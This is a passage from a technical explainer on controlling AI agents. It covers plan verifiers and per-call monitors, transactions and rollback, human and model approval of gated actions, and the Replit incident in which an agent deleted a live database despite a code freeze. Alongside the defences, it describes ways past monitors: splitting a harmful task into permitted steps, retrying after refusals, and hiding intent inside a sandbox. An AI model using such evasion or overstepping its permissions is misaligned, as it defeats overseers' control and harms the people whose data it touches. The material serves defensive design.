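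For each task, the agent writes a plan as a state machine. A verifier program tests every path through the plan before the agent calls any tool. If any path cancels a booking without the required flight check, the verifier rejects the plan and the agent repairs it, up to eight times. The agent may still stray from an approved plan, so a second program, SpecMonitor, checks every call against the rules and the calls made so far. It blocks a call that comes too early, and the agent can see from the plan what it should do instead.

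He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four models and found no rule violations. Among the other methods, the best result for any model and set of tasks was 93 percent of tasks without a violation. SOTERIA also finished more tasks cleanly. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, count a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule:

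| Tasks | Success, best other method | Success, SOTERIA | Cost per task, no safeguards | Cost per task, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail orders (114) | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents (43) | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

SOTERIA costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan each time the customer says something. It saves money on single requests, where one plan is enough and prevents wasted steps.

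He and colleagues measured violations with the same rules that SpecMonitor enforces, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The score shows that the monitor works, but a harmful action that no rule mentions would not count as a violation. While auditing the results, they also corrected some wrongly translated rules and added missing ones. A company would probably have to do the same after its agents had begun work.

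Most of the protection came from checking each call. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified one, 12 when it could reuse ready-made parts of plans, and none once SpecMonitor was running. These tests never ran SpecMonitor without a plan, so they don't show how much the plan contributes to the higher success rates. Weaker models can also complete fewer tasks with safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 16.3 percent of the file tasks without safeguards, ignoring violations, and 9.3 percent with SOTERIA.

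The plan has one clear advantage, because a monitor can block a deletion that has no preview before it but can't force the agent to check the result afterwards. SOTERIA tests in advance whether every path to a successful finish includes the required follow-up, and checks for unfinished obligations when the task ends. Acme could use one rule to require a dry run before every deletion and another to require verification after it. For each set of tasks, He and colleagues wrote between 24 and 41 rules, which took a few hours.

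### A harmful outcome in small steps

In Acme's table, an agent can hide up to 20 records in one request without asking anyone. A hijacked or mistaken agent could therefore split the 1,200 deletions into 60 requests of 20. The dry runs would still catch the 38 records under legal hold, but the other 1,162 would disappear without Maria's approval.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in AgentSpec, a system that checks each tool call against hand-written rules. AgentSpec doesn't react when an attacker breaks a harmful task into permitted steps, because each step satisfies the rules.

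Acme can fix this case by assigning the tier based on a running total of records. If the limit is 20 records a day for the agent and all its sub-agents, the second request already needs approval. Approving a single call must not accidentally raise that limit. *Agenra* keeps approvals separate from limits, so an agent with permission to send one message in a task can't send a second just because a reviewer approved its text.

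An agent could still hide 20 records a day and finish in 60 days. As with the refund caps, a second limit over a longer period helps. A limit of 100 records a quarter would make the job take three years, though ordinary cleaning would need approval more often.

Totals don't help when the harm comes from a series of different actions. Suppose an agent exports the customer list to an internal file, moves the file to a shared folder, and then turns on public links for that folder. Each action might be in tier 1 or 2, and each happens only once, but together they publish the customer list.

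To catch this, the system has to take earlier actions into account. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* evaluates every action against the agent's identity, its task and the resources the task has already touched. This history can only reduce what the agent may do. After the export, the agent would lose the right to create public links, or its request to create one would move up to tier 3. The history has to stay with the file as well as the task. Otherwise, the agent could export the list on Monday and share the folder in a new task on Tuesday.

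Somebody also has to anticipate that exporting and sharing are dangerous together. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* proposes a method called DART that follows the whole run, intervenes when it drifts towards harm and identifies the text that contributed. DART gets less useful work done, scoring 85 percent on utility against 91 percent for ToolShield, a rival that gives the agent fixed safety advice. Acme could treat DART's detection of drift as a warning and raise the tier of the agent's next action. A false alarm would then add one request for approval without disrupting the rest of the task.

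## Transactions, rollback and actions that cannot be undone

If Acme's records agent hides the wrong customer records, the commit program can restore them because they never left Acme's database. The actions of an agent that takes orders are harder to reverse. It changes stock records, charges cards through a payment company and sends email, and Acme controls only the stock records.

### What a transaction guarantees

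A database *transaction* groups several steps so that all of them take effect or none do. Suppose a shop's database marks a kettle as sold and adds $45 to the day's takings. If the computer crashes between the two steps, the database undoes the first one when it restarts. Three properties matter most here:

- *Atomicity* means that the steps take effect together or not at all.
- *Isolation* means that other programs can't act on half-finished work.
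- *Durability* means that a crash can't erase a transaction after it commits.

A single database can provide all three. Separate databases can share a transaction through *two-phase commit*, in which each one first confirms that it can complete its part, and they commit only if all of them confirm. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atomix* that mail servers and ordinary web services don't offer this, and that a program placed in front of them can't add it.

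For the order agent, atomicity therefore covers only the stock records. Isolation is weaker too, because a charge can show up at the customer's bank as soon as the agent makes it. Durability still holds, but it can cause problems for Acme because the payment company keeps its record of a charge even if the agent's program crashes and loses track of it. Acme therefore needs a lasting log of every request.

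### Stock, a card and an email

Suppose Omar orders the last coffee grinder in stock, for $240. The agent reserves it, charges his card and writes a confirmation email. Then the warehouse reports that the grinder is broken.

| Step | Kind of effect | Until the order commits | If the order fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the grinder | Acme can hold it back | The change is a draft in the stock database | Discard the draft |
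| Charge $240 | Acme can offset it afterwards | The payment company has already taken the money | Refund $240 |
| Email Omar | Nobody can recall it | The message waits in an outbox | Delete the unsent message |

Both the email and the stock change can wait until the commit. After that, Acme can still correct its stock records, but Omar may already have read the email. Steps that cannot be undone should therefore come last.

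The refund is a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an earlier one. The *saga* pattern, which dates from 1987, splits a long job into small transactions and gives each one a compensating action. If a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Without an outbox, Omar's order might go like this:

```
reserve grinder → charge $240 → send confirmation → warehouse check fails

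release grinder ← refund $240 ← send correction
```

Acme's accounts now balance, but the refund may take days to reach Omar. If the charge overdrew his account, his bank may keep the overdraft fee. He may also have thrown out his old grinder after reading the confirmation.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared sagas with Atomix, their own system, which holds email back until commit. They tested each method in 500 trials where the agent's task failed or became invalid, so no email should have been sent. The saga sent the email in 400 trials and Atomix in none. Both sent all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks. But when the researchers mislabeled the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails it should have withheld.

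A saga also needs a suitable compensation for each tool. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and looks for an action that undoes it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If neither the developer nor the tool's description specifies one, a language model looks for one. If the model finds none, RAC assumes that the call had no side effects. This avoids errors for harmless operations such as printing text, but RAC would also skip Omar's email.

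In one test, the third of three flight bookings always failed and the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

### Cordon

*Cordon*, a June 2026 paper, describes a system that treats everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction. The system intercepts each tool call as the agent's program passes it on, when the call has exact arguments but hasn't changed anything yet. File changes go into *shadow state*, a version of the workspace that only the agent can read. Messages and other outgoing actions go into an outbox.

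Cordon also labels every tool result and records which later results, file changes and messages came from it. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and draft a Slack message from the summary. Each call looks normal, and a filter that searches the message for the key's exact text may find nothing. Because Cordon has recorded that the message came from the log, it can stop the message if the agent isn't authorised to send such material to that channel.

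Before the commit, Cordon checks the whole set of changes, messages and permissions against its rules. If they pass, it writes a list of what it is about to change, moves the files into place and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards them. After a crash, its next step depends on how far the task had got:

| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that any command ran | Aborts the task |
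| Partway through running commands | Leaves the task for a person to review |
| Checking the changes | Checks them again |
| About to commit | Compares the draft files with its list, then finishes if they match or rolls back if they don't |
| Message already sent on its way | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

The researchers tested Cordon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of harm, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the harm took effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while imitations of the existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26.

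The comparison favours Cordon, because the researchers chose harms that develop over several steps. Each existing defence also seems to have been tested only on the five cases built for it, so the total doesn't show what several defences would stop together. On samples of two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When a person approved every risky action, tasks took an average of 31 seconds instead of 26.

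A separate test ran five scripted failures three times each. Cordon typically rolled back the files in 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 runs. The restore command in Git, a common tool for tracking versions of code, typically left 73 differences behind because it ignores untracked files. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 runs but didn't restore changed file permissions. The test used only local files, so it doesn't cover refunds or other compensation.

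### Agentic Transaction

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) uses transactions mainly to keep an agent's mistakes from spreading into its later work. It defines an agentic transaction as a limited series of steps towards one task. Each step consists of the text the model receives, the action it requests and the feedback it gets. The series commits only if it meets the task's conditions and breaks no standing rule. Otherwise, the system rolls back the steps' effects or compensates for them.

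Their program for data analysis, ACID-Agent, works in short cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. Only validated results enter the agent's memory and workspace. The validation looks for program errors, asks a language model for criticism, and tests whether the code depends on what the agent found in the data. A small model does this last test by measuring how predictable the code is:

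*confidence = exp(average log-probability of the tokens)*

The result is a typical probability per token (a word or piece of a word), between 0 and 1. The small model calculates it with and without the agent's notes on the data. Suppose the filter "year ≥ 2015" scores 0.9 with the notes and 0.3 without them. If the system subtracts the two, the gap is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, which suggests that the notes support the filter. If the filter scores 0.8 without the notes, the gap is only 0.1 and the agent tries again. The test can therefore reject correct code that is easy to guess, and it doesn't check whether the notes are right.

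On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6 percent and Claude Code 64.0 percent when both used Qwen3.5-397B. With GLM-5.2, ACID-Agent led by only 77.4 to 74.2 percent and cost five times as much per task. The best evidence for the transaction idea comes from the benchmark's environmental tasks, where ACID-Agent's score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 percent when failed attempts could enter its memory and workspace.

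The two papers define success differently. In Cordon's main test, a run succeeds if no forbidden effect commits, even if the user's task remains unfinished. ACID-Agent is scored only on whether its answer is right, so a harmful side effect, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger, would not lower its score. An order agent needs to complete the task correctly and avoid forbidden effects.

### Where rollback falls short

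*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the party that acted must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the change. Once information is disclosed to an outsider, the third condition can never be met.

Even reading can cause trouble later, because what the agent has read stays in the model's prompt after every file is restored. A request to read a web page can also send data out in the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore built a guard that, once an agent has read data, asks for approval before any call that could send data to an unapproved destination.

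They replayed recorded runs to see where this guard would have paused. It caught all 29 of the attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that paused only calls that change something. All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as possible leaks. The guard raised the number of approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs from 1,895 to 1,904.

Other agents may also act on provisional results. While Omar's order is pending, Acme's purchasing agent might see that no grinders are left and order 50 more, and cancelling Omar's order wouldn't cancel that purchase. Atomix avoids this by making later transactions wait until earlier ones on the same resource have finished, and by restarting any that relied on outdated data. In a test where some agents cancelled an order while others changed its address, agents without this protection produced about five conflicts per run,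 while agents using Atomix produced none in 100 runs. However, an agent that hangs can hold up the others, and people or programs outside Atomix can still see a charge before it commits.

Rolling back late can destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had one writer edit a file after the agent did, then restored the agent's starting copy, which erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict.

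The compensating action may fail, perhaps because Omar's card has expired or the agent is allowed to make charges but not refunds. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensating action has its own permissions and can fail in its own ways. The order therefore has to stay open until the refund succeeds.

Acme also has to find out what happened before it can offset an action. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on workflows where the service completed an action but its reply got lost. The agents finished 83.5 percent of tasks under normal conditions, but recovered from lost replies in only 46.7 percent of the cases they could normally handle. Reference numbers like those in CapLease prevented all duplicates at the three services that checked them. Repeated requests still caused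 duplicates at the six of twelve services that had no protection.

These failures were artificial, but Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied natural ones, in which an agent's code crashed after making some of its changes. They estimate that 24.6 percent of the recoveries left harm behind. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in their sample repeated something already done, and others deleted data or ordered the wrong product. In three cases the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. Most of the sample came from older or smaller models, so current ones may do better.

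### Delay windows and protected backups

A *delay window* is a fixed wait between a request and its effect, during which someone can cancel. The wait must be longer than people need to react. If the 3,000 faulty calls in the earlier ten-minute example were emails, a 15-minute delay would keep all of them in the outbox. With a five-minute delay, 1,500 would already have gone out.

The mail service must enforce the wait, and the agent must not be able to shorten it. The same goes for the 30 days in which Acme can restore a hidden record, because an agent that can empty the trash can end that period at once. Delays also hold up urgent messages such as password resets, so Acme should set the length of each delay according to the harm a mistake could do.

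Backups protect against deletions that nobody notices in time, but an agent with broad rights over an account may be able to delete the backups there too. Acme should keep them in a separate account whose credentials the agent never receives. The backup program needs permission to add copies but not to change or delete old ones. The storage service can also block all deletions for, say, 35 days, even by an administrator. A live mirror of the database is no substitute for backups, because it copies a deletion within seconds.

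A backup restores only the data that existed when it was made. If Acme copies its database at two in the morning and an agent deletes the database at five in the afternoon, the backup is missing 15 hours of orders. Acme can make a fresh copy just before an agent makes a risky change. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, the system has to confirm that this copy exists, and otherwise treats the change as one it can't undo.

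### Rollback in place of prior approval

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should often check an agent's results afterwards instead of approving its actions beforehand, because it is usually easier to judge a result than to read the code that will produce it. This works well when, for example, a developer can look at a changed web page and restore the old version. It would also spare people many of the routine approvals they tend to click through.

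Patil and colleagues concede that some actions cannot be undone, such as an email sent some time ago. For these they propose "damage confinement", which restricts the agent before it acts, for example by letting it read email but not send it.

Few tools seem to offer a complete undo. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, of which 203 can change or disclose something. They rated 31 of those fully restorable and 115 irreversible. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, he agreed with about half and rated most of the others harder to undo. In their replay, saving copies of files beforehand would have removed one of the 1,904 approval requests in harmless runs, and 14 requests in runs under attack. The runs came mostly from simulated office work and customer service, so saving copies would probably help a coding agent more.

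Recovery features also have a poor public record. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) examined 38 agent products and found 128 reports of people using the products' recovery features in real work. Only 19 reports described a full recovery, including just one of the 15 about rollback. These aren't failure rates, because people mostly report software problems when something breaks. But none of the products could compensate for an agent's effects on outside services, as Omar's refund requires.

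Rollback can reasonably replace approval for changes to Acme's own files and records, as long as Acme has a protected copy and nobody outside has seen or relied on the change. Charges and emails still need limits or approval beforehand.

A large rollback may need approval as well. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that undid correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, a gate blocked destructive calls until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The gate reduced two measures of the resulting damage by about 70 percent.

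## Who approves a gated action, and how fast

A gate that waits for a person works only if somebody has time to read the request. Suppose Acme runs 20 agents, each of them reaches a gate 30 times an hour, and a careful review takes two minutes:

*reviewers needed = agents × gated actions per hour × share sent to a person × hours per review*

If every gated action goes to a person, Acme needs 20 × 30 × 1 × 1/30, or 20 full-time reviewers, one for each agent. One reviewer can handle 30 of the 600 requests an hour, so one is enough only if at most 5 percent reach a person. At 5 percent the reviewer has no slack, so requests that arrive in bunches would pile up. If requests arrive at random and Acme sends 4 percent to the reviewer, those requests wait an average of four minutes before the reviewer opens them. At 2.5 percent, the average wait is one minute.

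Acme could also send all 600 actions to one person, who would then have six seconds for each. A human would still approve every action, but with little time to do more than click a button. How Acme sorts actions into tiers therefore determines whether human approval is a real check.

### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests if 999 in 1,000 were harmless. The share of harmful requests that users reject matters more.

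Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work without being told which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline security researchers call *approval fatigue*. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing the prompts with automatic review. But even if real reviewers refused three times as often, they would miss more than half the dangerous commands.

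Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or reject each action. They spent under eight seconds on each and approved 40 percent of the seven. Some of these approvals seem harmless, since most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

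For a second group, a model handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. That is close to the best a filter can do, but participants still approved 46 percent of the seven. A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the requests came, they approved 67 percent of the excessive ones. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so comparing it with the other two is less reliable than the figures within each group.

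Fatigue may not be the only cause, because people also tend to check a system less when it usually works, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that those who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, which fits this explanation. Overall, 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61 percent of those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help, since 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The answers were self-reported, the sample wasn't meant to be representative, and the results don't establish cause and effect.

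Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking.

Experienced users may instead be supervising differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns instead of 5. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That is sensible for file edits, but interrupting the agent is too late once a payment has gone out.

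### Fixed rules and model reviewers

A fixed rule can decide a request in milliseconds, and it stays consistent however many requests it handles. It suits actions whose danger depends on something measurable, such as the size of a refund. Claude Code's automatic mode uses rules for most of its decisions. It allows file reads and edits inside the project without further review and sends the rest to a model.

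But people can write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic reports that 43 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which can run any program the agent writes. Automatic mode ignores such rules.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer. When the agent requests an action outside its sandbox, a separate agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely impact, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. If the reviewer denies the request, it gives a reason, and the first agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews the request without giving the agent more permissions.

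The review should happen in a fresh conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judging the same actions missed more of the risky ones when the action appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that the action came from the same model didn't have this effect. Anthropic goes further and gives its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so text planted in a web page can't reach the reviewer through a tool result. But the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up.

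Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to the 1,053 testers. But *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The study used 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, each with a reference answer that defined what the agent was allowed to change. The agents proposed 143 actions outside those limits. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54 percent of the ones from its own agent, Qwen Code's approved 80 percent and Codex's approved 93 percent.

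The two results are compatible because the actions differ. In one of the 128 tasks, a user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without specifying whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the reviewer approved. The command didn't look dangerous, and nothing in the request or the data prohibited it. The same was true of 132 of the 143 actions. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits to each request, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model didn't reliably help. For Codex, the stronger model approved 82 of 84 forbidden actions, and the usual one approved 77.

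A clear statement of scope also improved the agents' behavior. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions. Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the reference answers, which were probably more precise than what a busy user would write. Acme could write a scope statement once for each kind of task instead of relying on every user to remember to include one.

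### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

A reviewer that sounds accurate can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a model catches 80 percent of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 100 | about 108 |
| Allowed | 2 | about 9,890 | about 9,892 |
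| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about one flagged action in 13 is harmful, but the model still saves a lot of work. At two minutes per action, a person needs 3.6 hours to review the flagged actions and would need 333 hours to review all 10,000. However, Acme's 20 agents would get through 10,000 gated actions in about 17 hours, so the model would miss two harmful ones every two working days.

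If the reviewer does no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6 percent, they will stop about one of the eight flagged harmful actions and approve the other seven. A reviewer who matched Yan's second group, which refused 54 percent, would stop about four. Acme would prevent more harm by blocking all 108 flagged actions, but that would also block about 100 legitimate ones. A human check after the model can therefore make the system less safe if the reviewer can overrule the model and doesn't look closely. Reviewers will probably look less closely when 12 of every 13 alarms are false.

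Reducing false alarms helps the reviewer more than reducing misses. If the model flagged 0.1 percent of harmless actions instead of 1 percent, the reviewer would get 18 requests, eight of them harmful. Catching 90 percent of harmful actions instead of 80 percent would stop one more harmful action but leave the reviewer with 109 requests.

Anthropic published figures for an earlier version of its reviewer that raised far fewer false alarms. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17 percent of dangerous actions that went beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, if ten of 10,000 actions were harmful, the reviewer would flag about 48 actions, including eight of the harmful ones. The test set had only 52 of these dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified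 the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

Both products return a refusal to the agent first, which spares people most false alarms. Claude Code prompts a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. But a hijacked agent can retry too. If the reviewer caught each attempt with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, an attacker would have a 49 percent chance of getting at least one of three attempts through. The real chance should be lower, because the same model will probably judge similar attempts similarly. For the most serious actions, suspending the task after the first refusal would be safer.

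### Several agents, or two people

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a person for high-stakes ones. They also suggest separating the agents' roles, so that one reads, another coordinates and another acts.

The benefit of having several agents approve an action depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three models, each as good as the one in the table, vote on every action and a majority decides. If their errors are independent, they miss about one of the ten harmful actions and wrongly flag only three harmless ones. If all three must approve, they miss almost nothing but flag about 300 harmless actions. If the three always make the same mistakes, Acme gains nothing from the second and third models.

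Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Two closely related Llama models did so 97 percent of the time. Models from the same company or built on the same base tended to share more errors. Using models from different companies helps only partly, because the more accurate models made similar errors even when their makers and designs differed.

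Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this into a number:

*effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)*

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

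Voting can also do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. None of these tests involved approving an agent's actions, where models may share errors more or less often, but they are a good reason not to treat agreement among agents as strong evidence. Acme would probably gain more by giving its reviewers different jobs. Ordinary code could check limits, a model could compare the action with the user's request, and a dry run could count what would change.

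People make correlated errors too, for example when the second approver assumes the first one checked. The second approver should therefore decide before learning the first one's answer, and neither should be the person who gave the agent the task. If two people each catch 80 percent of harmful actions independently, together they catch 96 percent. Two people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would together catch about a quarter. Two approvals take twice the working time and usually a longer wait, so they make sense only for a few actions, such as permanently erasing customer records.

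### What the approver needs to see

Despite its own study, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study is limited evidence against this advice because it measured people clicking through a long series of command prompts. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of those prompts but 39 percent of the plans it shows them. Some of the plan rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but people evidently do read and object when a request is rare and written in terms they can judge.

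A command often doesn't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows whatever code is in that file. Suppose one of Acme's agents wants to run `python3 cleanup.py`. The approval screen could show this instead:

```
effect:        deletes 214 files from the shared test folder
scope:         205 files are Dana's, 9 belong to another team
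reversible:    yes, for 7 days
requested by:  Dana, at 10:42: "clear out my old test files"
also read:     one email from outside Acme
```

The effect has to be exact, because "cleans up old files" could mean 200 files or 20,000. The approver can see the problem here from the scope line, since Dana asked only about her own files. Approvers also need to know whether the action is reversible so they can judge how much care the decision needs. The last two lines give the source of the request, so the approver can compare the action with what Dana wrote and notice that an outsider may have influenced it. A summary written by the agent can mislead the approver, so each line should come from the systems that hold the data and the original request.

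Some evidence suggests that such details help. In Yang and colleagues' tests, when the limits of the task were clear, giving model reviewers the tool outputs and each target's current owner and status reduced their misses from 9 to 1 percent. Without clear limits, the same details made no overall difference. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code approved destructive commands without close review less often, though they may simply be more careful.

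Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. The researchers recommend letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If Dana's colleague refuses the deletion above, the agent shouldn't then ask to delete the same files in two smaller batches. The researchers also warn against turning repeated approvals into a permanent rule, because the person may have kept approving only out of tiredness.

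Acme can measure this directly by occasionally adding a harmless test request to the real ones, as in Anthropic's study. A reviewer who approves it needs a break, fewer requests or a better screen.

### Do gates cancel the benefit of speed?

Agents are useful partly because they don't wait for people. Mehta and Agarwal write in their article on Azure SRE Agent that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". A four-minute wait for a reviewer and a two-minute review delay an agent by six minutes, enough time to make 1,800 calls at 5 a second.

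The usual reply is that most actions need no approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A model reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, so only three requests reached a person, compared with 720 under manual approval. At the same ratio, a person would review two or three of the 600 gated actions Acme's agents attempt each hour, which would take about five minutes. Anthropic similarly found that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible, although a model classified the calls and couldn't always tell whether an action was real.

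This reply is convincing for coding, where an agent can do most of its work on a private copy, but weaker for an agent whose main job is to take the gated action. An invoice agent may read 200 documents without interruption to prepare one payment, but the supplier still has to wait if nobody approves the payment until morning. Acme can shorten the delay by letting the agent start on the next invoice and by having someone review payments at fixed times during the day.

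The small number of gates also doesn't show whether the agent's ungated actions are safe. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intent could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks, and that testers had misled the reviewer into approving commands. They don't expect such a system to offer guarantees. Acme still has to make sure the agent can't do serious harm with the actions it may take without approval.

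In an emergency, waiting for approval can be more dangerous than acting without it. If an agent detects at three in the morning that a thief is using an employee's account, but can't respond until someone approves it at nine, the thief has six more hours to use the account. Acme could approve a narrow response in advance, allowing the agent to suspend one account at a time for up to eight hours but never to delete one.

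## Real incidents tested against the three controls

Most of the evidence for identities, narrow permissions and gates comes from tests. Real incidents show whether the same weaknesses cause trouble outside a test, but they are harder to interpret. Nobody can rerun an incident with an extra control in place, so any claim about what would have helped is an inference. Its reliability depends largely on how much the affected organisation has published about the agent's permissions.

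### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. According to a Fast Company article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the app and its database were both on Replit, and he had been working with the agent for nine days. He had declared a code freeze and, SFist (2025) reports, told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the live database anyway. Okta's *AI Agent Security* reports that it erased 1,206 executives' records in seconds.

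The best evidence about the agent's permissions is a post by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, which LatestLY reproduces. He wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. So an agent meant for development work could change live data.

Replit's main remedy was least privilege. The Stack quotes Masad as saying that automatic separation of the development and live databases would "prevent this categorically". That is convincing for this kind of deletion, because an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, whatever its prompt contains. A separate identity alone wouldn't have prevented the deletion, since everyone knew which agent had done it. But the development agent still needs a different identity from the program that runs the app, so that the live database can block the agent without blocking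 the program.

The freeze and the instruction to show changes first were meant as gates, but they seem to have existed only as text in the agent's prompt. If the database itself had rejected all changes during the freeze, the deletion would have failed without anyone having to read an approval request.

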